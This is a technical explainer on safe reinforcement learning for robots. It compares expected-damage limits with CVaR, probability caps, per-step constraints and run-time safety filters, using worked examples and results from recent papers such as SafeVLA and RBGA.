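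Counting substitutes for damage, such as unsafe steps or hard contacts, makes checking much faster because they are more common than accidents. Suppose major accidents happen only after a car gets too close to something, and one such close call in a thousand ends in a major accident. A limit of one major accident per billion miles then becomes a limit of one close call per million miles, which takes only 3 million miles without a close call to confirm. This shorter test relies on the figure of one in a thousand. If the true figure were one in ten, a car that just met the limit on close calls would have a hundred times the permitted number of major accidents, and the 3-million-mile test would probably not reveal it.

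## Is a limit on expected damage strict enough?

A limit on expected damage doesn't rule out rare accidents, and tests may be too short to reveal them. Suppose policy A causes damage of 0.5 in every run, while policy B causes damage of 500 in one run out of 1,000 and none in the rest. Both have an expected damage of 0.5, so both satisfy a limit of 0.5 per run. If B has a slightly higher expected return, it ranks above A.

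Most owners would see a big difference between A, which chips a cup in every run, and B, which works perfectly for months and then wrecks the kitchen. Over 1,000 runs, B has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such accident. Over the worst 1 per cent of runs, A's damage averages 0.5 and B's averages 50, because one of B's ten worst runs in 1,000 causes damage of 500 and the other nine cause none. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) criticises CPO and methods that adjust a multiplier for limiting the expected total cost without controlling the *tail*, meaning the rare runs with the highest costs.

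### What the limit does rule out

If damage is never negative, Markov's inequality gives:

P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C] / x ≤ D_safe / x

Here C is the total damage in a run and x is any positive amount. With D_safe = 0.5, damage of 50 or more can occur in at most 1 per cent of runs, and damage of 500 or more in at most 0.1 per cent. B's accidents happen exactly as often as this allows. The bound never reaches zero, so the limit also permits a far worse accident if it is rare enough, such as damage of 50,000 in one run out of 100,000. An owner could lower D_safe, but it would have to be 0.0005 to bound damage of 500 or more to one run in a million. That limit would also exclude A and any policy that chips a cup more than once in 1,000 runs.

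The torque method of Held and colleagues partly avoids this problem because, under their assumptions, the torque limit also caps the worst damage. At their simulated maximum of 3 N·m, an unsafe step could do at most 3 units of damage, which is six times their expected-damage limit of 0.5, compared with 1,000 times the limit for B's accident. However, the torque limit rises towards that maximum as the arm's safety record improves, which moves the arm from A's pattern of frequent, mild damage towards B's rare, severe damage.

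The table applies several stricter requirements to A and B. It assumes that all the damage in a run happens in one step, and only when the robot breaks its safety condition.

| Requirement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage is at most 0.5 | Meets it | Meets it |
| At most 1% of runs have damage above 5 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Damage averages at most 5 over the worst 1% of runs | Meets it | Fails |
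| The expected damage of a run's worst step is at most 0.5 | Meets it | Meets it |
| No step ever has damage above 0.5 | Meets it | Fails |
| No run ever has damage above 5 | Meets it | Fails |
| The safety condition holds in every state | Fails | Fails |

### A cap on the probability of large damage

A probability cap has the form:

P(C > x) ≤ β

The owner chooses x, the level above which damage counts as large, and β, the largest share of runs in which damage may exceed x. B's damage exceeds 5 in 0.1 per cent of runs, so B passes when x is 5 and β is 1 per cent. The cap does not depend on how far damage exceeds x, so B would still pass if its accident did damage of 5 million instead of 500. This type of cap suits cases where all damage above x is about equally bad, for example when x is the point at which the robot is beyond repair.

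A learner could record 1 for each run above x and 0 for the others, then limit the average. With a small β, however, very few runs have a 1, so the estimates are poor. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean μ and variance σ² of the damage instead. Cantelli's inequality states that, for x above μ:

P(C ≥ x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (x − μ)²)

Their method requires the right-hand side of the inequality to be at most β. The inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, so a policy that meets this requirement also meets the original cap.

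Calculating the variance requires the average of C², but adding up the squared damage of each step doesn't give C². Tangri and Calliess solve this by adding the damage so far, y, to the robot's state. A step with damage c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc. For example, damage of 3 after earlier damage of 10 adds 9 + 60 = 69, which takes the square from 100 to 169. The algorithm can treat these increases as a second kind of damage and limit them with small updates like those of CPO.

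B has a variance of about 250, so Cantelli's bound puts its probability of causing damage of 5 or more at no more than 93 per cent. The true probability is 0.1 per cent, so the method would reject B under a 1 per cent cap that B meets. The excessive caution is welcome here because variance, unlike that probability, depends on how severe the accident is. But the algorithm has to estimate the variance from runs, and a batch of 50 has a 95 per cent chance of containing none of B's accidents, in which case the estimate is zero.

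### A cap on the average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average damage over the worst share β of runs. It can be calculated as:

CVaR_β = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / β }

For A, the best choice is η = 0.5, which gives a CVaR of 0.5. For B with β = 1 per cent, the best choice is η = 0, which gives a CVaR of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the usual constraint, which requires CVaR to be at most a set limit. If that limit is 5, A meets the constraint but B does not.

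CVaR is never lower than expected damage, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the same limit on expected damage. It also meets the probability cap with the same x and β. The method based on Cantelli's inequality is stricter than the CVaR limit. With β = 2 per cent and x = 50, B meets the probability cap and the CVaR limit (its CVaR is 25), but fails the Cantelli test because its bound of 9 per cent is above β.

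For accidents rarer than β, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on expected damage that is 1/β times stricter. B causes damage in fewer than 1 per cent of its runs, so its CVaR at 1 per cent is its expected damage multiplied by 100, or 50. The policy that causes damage of 50,000 in one run out of 100,000 also has a CVaR of 50, so a CVaR limit can't distinguish a rare accident from a rarer and worse one with the same expected damage.

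Kim and Oh limit CVaR while changing the policy only slightly at each update. They assume that total damage is normally distributed, which makes CVaR the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. They tested the method on simulated navigation tasks and on a real wheeled robot, a Jackal. They report that it performed 1.93 times as well as the methods they compared it with and met the constraints in every experiment.

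Assuming a bell curve can badly understate the risk of rare accidents. For B, it gives a CVaR of 43 at 1 per cent, not far from the true 50, but at 0.1 per cent it gives 54 when the true value is 500. Tangri and Calliess found the same problem with their trained policies. In one task, a bell curve with the measured mean and variance understated the probability of exceeding the threshold by a factor of about two million.

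They compared their method with a CVaR method and others on three simulated tasks, with a probability cap of 2 per cent and 30 random seeds. Depending on the task, damage meant the energy used by a running four-legged robot, contact with hazards on the way to a goal, or steps onto icy squares of a small grid. The table covers the second half of training.

| Task | Seeds within the cap: Cantelli | Seeds within the cap: CVaR | Return: Cantelli | Return: CVaR | Return: no limit |
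|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 100% | 0% | 81 | 123 | 1,321 |
| Hazards | 87% | 87% | 4.0 | 6.4 | 69.0 |
| Icy grid | 87% | 53% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The Cantelli method was at least as reliable as the CVaR method in each task, but four of its 30 seeds broke the cap in two of them. CPO with a record of 0 or 1 per run did much worse. None of its seeds stayed within the cap in two tasks, and only 7 per cent did in the third. The Cantelli method's safety greatly reduced its return, to about 6 per cent of the unconstrained return in the first two tasks. Much of this loss comes from Cantelli's inequality. The four-legged robot exceeded its energy threshold in 0.2 per cent of runs, a tenth of what the cap allowed.

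Energy use is also easy to learn from because every run uses some. Tangri and Calliess prove that their estimates remain stable for small β only if runs with a cost are more common than β. B's accidents do not meet this condition for a cap of 2 per cent, and most crockery breakages probably don't either.

### Limits on every step

A limit on the total for a run may be unsuitable when one bad moment is irreversible. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a robot that holds a glass and must not let go until the glass is on a stable surface. They want the expected cost to stay within a limit w at every step. Enforcing a separate constraint for each step takes too much computation in long runs, so they limit the expected cost of the worst step instead:

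E[max c_t] ≤ w

The robot keeps a record of the highest cost so far. When a step's cost exceeds that record, the robot adds the difference to it. With costs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the additions are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5, the highest cost in the run. This turns a maximum into a sum, which an algorithm like CPO can limit. Zhao and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on simulated locomotion tasks.

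Despite its name, this requirement doesn't exclude B. The worst step costs 500 in one run out of 1,000 and nothing in the others, so its expected cost is 0.5, the same as A's. To exclude B, the limit has to hold in every run:

P(c_t ≤ w) = 1 for every step t

Wachi and colleagues also describe a version in which the limit changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road. This version can also express a safety condition such as a maximum tilt for the hand. The robot must then keep its unsafety rate at zero, which neither A nor B does. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee such strict safety during training without prior knowledge of how the robot moves.

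### Safety with probability one

An owner may accept small damage but want a firm maximum for each run:

P(C ≤ x) = 1

A meets this with x = 0.5, while B fails for any x below 500. *Saute RL* (2022) argues that safety-critical tasks need this kind of requirement, since a 99 per cent chance of landing a plane safely may not be enough. Its method adds the remaining damage budget to the state and applies an infinite penalty once the budget runs out. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget then has an expected return of minus infinity.

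The penalty has to be infinite for this argument to work. With a penalty of 1,000, B would lose only one unit of expected return, because its damage exceeds the limit in one run out of 1,000. B could still beat A if its expected return before the penalty were more than one unit higher than A's.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the robot may cause no damage at all, which means a limit of zero on expected damage. The algorithm permanently rules out an action the first time it causes damage. It also rules out any action that leads to a state where every action has been ruled out. The robot learns which actions to rule out separately from learning its task. Castellano and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many states and actions, the robot finds every unsafe action after a finite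 expected number of trials.

A robot that learns this way finds out that an action is dangerous only by causing damage. If an action causes damage with probability p, the robot must try it an average of 1/p times before damage occurs. If B's fault lies in one action per run, the robot needs about 1,000 runs to find it and causes damage of 500 in doing so. The guarantee therefore applies only to the final policy.

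Zero tolerance does make unsafe actions easier to identify. Suppose an action causes damage slightly more than 1 per cent of the time. Under zero tolerance, the robot discards it at the first accident, which takes about 100 tries on average. If the owner tolerates damage up to 1 per cent of the time, one accident is only weak evidence that the action exceeds the limit. The robot may need up to about 1,540 tries on average, according to Castellano and colleagues' formula. That figure is for a test with at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly discarding an action whose damage rate is 0.5 per cent or less.

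### A budget that decides which actions are allowed

A running budget can also enforce a limit without an infinite penalty. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, first estimate Q_min(s, a), the lowest expected future damage that the robot can achieve after taking action a in state s. This includes the damage from the action itself. If b is the remaining budget, the robot may take only actions with:

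Q_min(s, a) ≤ b

After an action with damage c, the new budget is:

b′ = (b − c) / γ

The division by γ allows for discounting, which this example ignores. Suppose the limit is 10 and the arm has already caused damage of 6, so its remaining budget is 4. A fast swirl would cause damage of 3 now and at least 2 later, a total of at least 5, so the rule blocks it. A slow swirl would cause 1 now and at least 2 later, so the arm may choose it, which leaves a budget of 3 for the later damage.

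The rule is exact when the environment is deterministic. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a robot that starts with a sufficient budget always has an allowed action and never exceeds its limit. Conversely, a deterministic policy that meets the limit never takes a blocked action, because its future damage can't be lower than Q_min. The learner can therefore maximise reward among the allowed actions without a multiplier.

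Chance breaks this argument. Suppose an action is harmless in itself, but in one case out of 1,000 it leads to a state where damage of 500 is unavoidable. Its Q_min is 0.5, so a robot with a budget of 0.5 may take it. In the unlucky case, the robot then needs a budget of 500 and has 0.5, so no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update for such settings:

b′ = V_min(s′) + (b − Q_min(s, a)) / γ

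Here V_min(s′) is the lowest expected future damage from the next state. In the unlucky case the budget rises to 500, and in the other 999 cases it falls to zero, so it still averages 0.5. This version provably keeps expected damage within the limit, but it allows B because it raises the budget whenever the robot has bad luck.

The budget rule can also be stricter than the original limit. In the earlier cup example, the best feasible policy swirled fast in a quarter of the runs and earned 5.5 on average. The rule blocks the fast swirl, whose expected damage of 2 exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the arm always swirls slowly and earns 4. Some owners may prefer that, since the arm no longer chooses its speed at random.

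Brahmanage and Kumar trained policies from recorded data for 38 simulated tasks, with three random seeds, three damage limits and 20 test episodes for each combination. Average damage was within the limit in every task. In one button-pressing task, damage averaged 79 per cent of the limit, with a reported spread of 210 per cent. Damage can't be negative, so some results must have been well over the limit.

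They also trained a simulated ship on about two years of traffic records from the Singapore Strait. It reached its goal in 88 per cent of voyages and came within 555 metres of another vessel in 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains in the records. Chance could explain that four-point difference, given 300 simulated voyages. The three other methods tested had fewer close encounters but reached the goal less often. One had close encounters in 11 per cent of voyages and never reached the goal, another had them in 17 per cent and reached it in 23 per cent, and the third had them in 23 per cent and reached it in 73 per cent.

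### The case for limiting the average

Expected damage is easier to optimise than stricter alternatives. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its similarity to expected return, which lets the same algorithms handle both. CVaR does not break down into separate steps as expected damage does, according to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026). Standard methods for optimising CVaR also need many runs, though the paper reports that adding a term that learns from all the runs greatly reduces the number needed. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) found direct updates under a CVaR constraint fragile and had to restrict their size. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites proofs that the problem can be computationally hard when limits must hold at every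 step with probability one.

This argument is good when damage is frequent and mild, but much weaker when accidents are rare. One run is enough to measure A's expected damage. Measuring B's with a standard error of 10 per cent of its true value takes about 100,000 runs. A few hundred runs will probably include no accidents, and B will then look perfectly safe whether the algorithm estimates the mean, the variance or the CVaR.

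The average is also the right measure for an owner who can spread the losses over many runs. Over a million independent runs, B causes total damage of about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent, so a large fleet operator has little reason to prefer A. By contrast, a household using B for 2,000 runs a year has no accidents in about one year out of seven, but damage of 1,500 or more in about one year out of three. The fleet operator's case also depends on accidents being independent, and a flaw in a shared policy could damage many kitchens on the same day.

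An owner who considers one accident of 500 worse than 1,000 chipped cups can give the accident a higher damage value. If it counts as 5,000, B's expected damage rises to 5 and B fails the limit. Squaring the damage of each run has a similar effect, giving averages of 0.25 for A and 250 for B. This answers the objection only for accidents that somebody has foreseen and can assign a damage value. Even then, any finite value permits an accident that is rare enough. At a value of 5,000, the limit of 0.5 permits one such accident in 10,000 runs. The limit also stops being a repair budget in euros, because the damage values now include the owner's aversion to severe accidents.

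Defenders of a limit on expected damage can also object that requiring zero risk may leave the robot with no feasible policy, or only useless ones. Wachi and colleagues agree that requiring safety with probability one usually reduces reward. But this objection applies only to the strictest requirements. A probability cap or a CVaR limit still permits some risk, and even a firm maximum for each run can allow minor damage, as it does for A.

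A firm maximum is easier to meet when the hardware limits the worst case. If the motors are too weak to cause more than 5 units of damage in a run, B's accident can't happen, and a limit on expected damage only has to control how often smaller accidents occur. This works only if weak motors prevent severe damage, and even a weak arm can spill a full cup onto a laptop.

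## Does training under a cost limit work for today's robot policies?

The policy that swirled the cup was a small neural network that read joint angles. Many newer robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of these, GR00T, completed 60 per cent of its simulated household trials when Balaji and colleagues tested it, but only 11 per cent without damage.

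Engineers train such policies mostly in simulators or on recorded data, where mistakes do no real damage. A damage limit in a simulator therefore serves mainly to produce a final policy that does little damage later, whereas Held and colleagues wanted to protect real objects while the robot learned.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, has three scores. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists them as the average return of a run, the average total cost of a run, and the average cost over the whole of training. Most headline results for newer robot policies leave out the average cost over training.

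### SafeVLA: a large model under a cost limit

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a vision-language-action model that had learned by imitation and trained it further under cost limits. The simulated robot had to find an object in a home, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch an object by doing both. The team used 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 object models.

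Five kinds of event count as unsafe:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but that is now out of view
- damaging fragile things near the target
- knocking down something in a precarious position, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Corner and equipment events add 1 to the cost at every step they occur. Other events add 1 when they are complete, so a falling knife counts as much as a single bump in a corner.

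Zhang and colleagues enforced the limit with the multiplier method, which raises the penalty for cost while the policy exceeds the limit. They set the limit, D_safe, to 20 per cent of the cost that a comparison method, FLaRe, had reached by the end of its training. FLaRe also trains an existing model further, but only for success at the task. For finding objects, its cost settled at 11.6 per run, which puts the limit at about 2.3. Choosing the limit this way is convenient but strange, because if FLaRe had caused more collisions, the new robot would have been allowed more in the same homes.

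The next table compares the result with FLaRe and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the cost from the reward as a penalty.

| Task | Success: FLaRe | Success: FLaRe with penalty | Success: SafeVLA | Cost: FLaRe | Cost: FLaRe with penalty | Cost: SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 82.2% | 75.0% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 4.76 | 1.85 |
| Pick up | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 7.50 | 0.37 |
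| Fetch | 60.5% | 45.0% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 18.19 | 8.08 |

Zhang and colleagues report that cost fell by 83.58 per cent compared with FLaRe, which matches the fall in the sum over the three tasks. Success rose by about three percentage points on average. A limit can't raise the best achievable return, since an unconstrained learner could choose the same careful policy, so the extra successes probably come from how the training went. In FLaRe's runs, higher cost was associated with failure, so a robot that learns not to get stuck in corners may also finish more tasks.

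The penalty baseline used only one weight, and a poor choice of weight could explain its results, so Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed weights. None that met the limit had as high a success rate as the adjusting multiplier.

On the test scenes, the policy's average cost for finding objects was 1.85, below the limit of 2.3. It is less clear whether the policy met the limit for fetching. If FLaRe's cost at the end of training was close to its test cost of 43.36, the limit was about 8.7. Zhang and colleagues give their own policy's cost as 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another, and only the lower figure would be within that limit. Both figures mean at least eight unsafe events per run, which is too many for a robot to be used in a kitchen.

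The model also exceeded the limit when the scenes looked different. With new colours, lighting or materials, or all three at once, the cost of finding objects rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit of 2.3 but far below FLaRe's cost in ordinary scenes. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained the model in plain one-room scenes without the five hazards. Its cost was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and its success rate fell from 86.5 to 64.5 per cent. A policy that stays within the limit in one set of homes may therefore exceed it in another.

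Zhang and colleagues say that their method eliminated runs with a cost above 10. This can't be true of every condition they tested, because the average cost of fetching with changed colours was 15.3. They also argue that the policy's safety no longer depends on whether it succeeds, since the correlation between cost and success was not significant at the 1 per cent level. The p-value was 0.014, which is weak evidence that there is no correlation. Their tests on practically impossible tasks support the claim better. FLaRe kept trying and averaged a cost of 71.7, while the constrained policy averaged 2.2 and often stopped moving after a while.

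There is little evidence from a real robot. The team ran the policy on a two-armed robot for one pick-up task, using separate software to turn camera images into object positions. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they don't give the number of trials, success rate or cost for this test, so we can't tell whether the policy stayed within the cost limit outside the simulator.

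*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that the multiplier method often leaves some violations or makes the policy too cautious. Its method learns to estimate from images whether the robot can still stay safe. Training maximises reward where the robot can stay safe and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. The paper reports 57 per cent less cost on average than SafeVLA across five benchmarks, with a success rate 0.13 higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the policy inside a learned video model that predicts the future costs of its actions.

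### RBGA: from recorded data to new experience

Recorded data rarely cover every situation, so a robot trained on recordings usually has to keep learning from its own actions. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, study this step for robot hands. They use a guide policy, which was trained on a million recorded steps per task and no longer changes, and an online policy, which starts untrained and improves with a multiplier method.

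While the guide is active, it and the online policy each propose an action at every step. The algorithm tracks b, the budget remaining for the run. A learned estimator predicts the further cost of each action, assuming that the online policy controls the rest of the run. The robot takes the guide's action if its predicted cost is within b and at most 1 higher than that of the online policy's action. Otherwise it takes the online policy's action, if that is within b. If neither is, it takes the action with the lower predicted cost.

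Yu and colleagues set the limit to 30 for a run of 75 steps. Suppose the hand has already accumulated a cost of 22, so that b is 8:

| Predicted cost, guide | Predicted cost, online policy | Robot follows | Predicted total for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 7 | Guide | 29.5 |
| 7.5 | 6 | Online policy | 28 |
| 8.5 | 7.9 | Online policy | 29.9 |
| 9 | 10 | Guide | 31 |

In the last row, the robot continues even though it expects to exceed its budget. Brahmanage and Kumar's budget rule would block both actions, but a robot hand in the middle of a throw has to take some action.

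The budget matters only during the first 40,000 of 100,000 training rounds. At the start of each run in this period, the algorithm randomly chooses how many steps the guide may take part in. The maximum falls from 75 to zero by the end of the period, and the online policy then acts alone. The finished policy therefore doesn't check a budget, and only the multiplier keeps its cost near the limit.

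The algorithm also has no budget check at the start of training, when the danger on a real robot hand would be greatest. It collects 500,000 steps before it starts learning, then trains the cost estimator for 2,000 rounds before using it. Under the published settings, this unchecked period lasts about 1.3 million steps, or some 17,600 full-length runs.

Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the combined policy can exceed the limit. If the online policy alone is within the limit, the excess is at most:

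(ζ + 2ε) × expected number of steps open to the guide

Here ζ is the permitted difference between the two predictions (1 in the experiments) and ε is the estimator's largest error. When the guide can be used throughout the run, the expected number of steps is 37.5. Even with perfect predictions, the bound therefore allows an expected cost of 67.5 when the limit is 30. The bound tightens as the guide's share shrinks, but it guarantees little in the early rounds.

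The main tests used four simulated tasks in which two hands pass a ball to each other or throw and catch it. The cost measured whether one or three joints of an index finger left their permitted range. This is a sensible proxy for strain on the hand, but it ignores anything the ball might hit. Across three random seeds, RBGA had higher rewards and success rates than six other methods, with its cost "close to" the limit. Yu and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table of final costs. Removing the budget check made cost take longer to come within the limit and did not improve reward, but even with the check, some early policies exceeded the limit.

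All this learning took place in simulation. Based on the settings, training took about 41 million steps per task, shared among 512 simulated robots running in parallel. A single real robot would need about 24 days of continuous movement to take that many steps at the cup arm's rate of 20 actions per second. For the hardware demonstration, the team trained a policy in simulation to grasp a cube, then ran it unchanged on a real arm and hand. They describe the grasp as successful and stable but give no success rate or cost. They also did not compare RBGA with a learner that had no limit, so how much the limit reduced reward is unknown.

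### Legged robots

Walking robots provide better measurements from hardware. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, to walk under a limit on the energy its motors use. Limiting energy uses the same mathematics as limiting damage, and energy is much easier to measure. At a walking speed of 0.1 metres per second, the limit was 60 joules per 24-second run, an average of 2.5 watts. Another limit kept the left and right legs moving symmetrically.

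The multiplier started at zero, so the simulated robot exceeded the energy limit early in training and then settled close to it. Huang and colleagues tested the finished policy in three simulators. In two of them it met the limit at all three walking speeds, but in the third it exceeded the limit by about 2 per cent at 0.15 metres per second and 5 per cent at 0.2.

On the real robot, the policy averaged 1.75 watts over ten runs, well within the 2.5-watt limit. A policy trained with an ordinary energy penalty averaged 3.91 watts, and a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot averaged 9.12. Huang and colleagues selected runs with similar speeds to make the comparison fair. This is reasonable, but selecting runs can also make a method look better than it is. All three controllers walked slightly faster than the target speed, so slow walking doesn't explain the policy's low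 power use.

The simulated robot seems to have lost little performance, as it walked for almost the full length of its runs and withstood pushes about as well as the one trained with the ordinary penalty. But Huang and colleagues chose the limit with performance in mind, trying values from 20 to 100 joules in steps of 20 and keeping the lowest at which the robot still walked steadily. This is a good way to save energy, but a limit on damage would normally have to be based on how much damage the owner can tolerate, even if the robot then walks badly.

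Adding limits made training harder. When Huang and colleagues also limited self-collision, foot clearance and the speed of the feet at contact, the simulated robot fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the self-collision limit. Self-collision is probably the closest to damage of all the costs in the study. They suspect that the learner lacked the information to predict it, and they kept self-collision as an ordinary penalty instead of a limit.

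*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) also criticises multiplier methods for becoming less stable as the number of limits grows. It describes an alternative that ends a simulated run with some probability whenever the robot breaks a limit, which lets standard algorithms handle many limits at once. In effect, though, this is still a penalty, equal to the probability of stopping multiplied by the reward the robot would have earned in the rest of the run.

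Neither approach protects a robot that learns on the real machine. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) report about 1,300, 960 and 300 violations per 1,000 training runs for three earlier constrained methods with four-legged robots. They attribute the violations to the delay in adjusting a multiplier, which may need many updates to rise from near zero to a useful value.

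Their own method adjusts the weights at every time step. With a single limit, the rule is:

penalty weight = min((estimated penalty / threshold)², 1)

reward weight = 1 − penalty weight

For a walking robot, the penalty is its tilt. The reward has a weight of 0.75 at half the permitted tilt, 0.19 at nine tenths, and zero at the threshold, where the robot learns only to straighten up. The estimate includes an allowance for exploration, so the weights shift before the robot reaches the threshold.

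In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot learned to walk this way with almost no violations of a tilt limit of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). A fixed penalty did nearly as well, with three violations in 25,000 time steps, but only after a search over many weights. The researchers also report that a physical four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling. Of these results, this one comes closest to what Held and colleagues wanted, although a robot can exceed its tilt limit without falling over.

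The table compares the four studies by the limit each one used.

| Study | During training | Finished policy in simulation | Real robot | Return given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No guarantee | Met for finding objects, exceeded in altered scenes | No costs reported | None compared with FLaRe |
| Yu and colleagues | Not met from the start | Close to the limit | No costs reported | Unknown |
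| Huang and colleagues | Exceeded early | Met in two simulators, slightly exceeded in a third | Met in ten selected runs | Little, at a limit chosen for this |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | Almost always met in simulation | Almost always met | Learned without falls | Unknown |

### Overriding unsafe actions while the robot runs

The main practical alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and put a separate filter between it and the motors. The filter checks each action and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe action. Held and colleagues' torque limit was a very simple filter of this kind.

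More elaborate filters predict what an action will do. A common type uses a *control barrier function*, h(s), a number that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For the cup, it could be the difference between the maximum tilt and the present one, u_lim − u(s). The filter then permits only actions that satisfy:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(present state)

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. Suppose the maximum tilt is 20°, the hand is at 18° and κ is 0.5. The remaining margin of 2° may shrink by at most half at each step, so the hand may tilt to 19° on this step and 19.5° on the next. If the policy's action would tilt the hand to 21° on this step, the filter stops it at 19°. If every prediction is correct and an allowed action is always available, the hand never tilts past 20°.

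*VLSA* (2025) argues for adding such a layer to vision-language-action models, and the layer it proposes needs no further training. The paper objects that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft goal, so the robot's behaviour still depends on a model's probabilistic output, with no explicit rule that enforces a boundary. This is a fair criticism of SafeVLA, whose costs rose when the colours in the room changed. A cupboard's colour wouldn't affect a filter that measures the distance to it, unless the colour caused errors in the camera system behind the measurement.

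But a filter needs much more while the robot is running: a formula for what is unsafe, sensors that measure every quantity in that formula, and a model of how each action changes those quantities. These are easy to provide for joint angles, harder for a cupboard, and very hard for a glass hidden behind a cereal box. A filter that receives only the current image at each step also misses obstacles that have left the robot's view, one of SafeVLA's five hazards, unless it keeps a map.

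Training under a cost limit needs a cost signal only during training. A simulator can supply this because it registers every collision, even one that the robot's cameras miss. The policy can also learn to avoid trouble well in advance. *SafeDojo* points out that existing methods that intervene at run time don't train the model to reduce costs far in the future. Such a method may stop an arm just before it hits a row of glasses, whereas a policy trained under a cost limit might approach from the other side.

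Filters can also reduce return, since they sometimes block useful actions. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that its filter, which corrects a learned policy's actions, earned 95 per cent of the reward of other safe learning methods, give or take 9 points, over eight simulated test suites. That loss is small, but the comparison methods had already lost some reward by meeting their own limits.

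Unlike training under a cost limit, a filter of this type is designed to prevent every violation of its safety condition, so it doesn't use a tolerated average such as D_safe. The method of Wendl and colleagues is an exception, because it hands control to a safe policy before the robot uses up its damage allowance.

A filter and training under a limit work well together. The filter can enforce the few conditions that engineers can write down and measure, such as joint ranges, speeds and forbidden zones, while training reduces harm that is hard to put into a formula. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) combines a learned policy with explicit constraints on a six-legged robot. Engineers can adjust these constraints after training, and the paper reports that doing so speeds up the transfer from simulation to the real robot. Changing the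 limit in SafeVLA would require retraining the model, for at least 15 million steps if the original schedule is a guide.

It is probably best to use the filter during training as well, because a policy trained without it may perform badly once the filter starts altering its actions. However, a policy trained with the filter can come to depend on it. An arm might learn to swing at full speed towards a wall because the filter always stops it in time and its return doesn't suffer. One remedy is to count each override as a cost and limit the expected number per run. This gives the policy an incentive to act safely by itself, with the filter as a backup.

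Combining a trained policy with a safety filter helps less when both fail in the same situations. If the policy attempts something harmful in 2 per cent of runs and the filter catches 95 per cent of these attempts, harm occurs in 0.1 per cent of runs. But if half of the attempts involve transparent glasses that neither the policy nor the filter can see, the filter misses those attempts and harm occurs in at least 1 per cent of runs. A force sensor in the wrist would add more protection here than another filter that uses the same camera.
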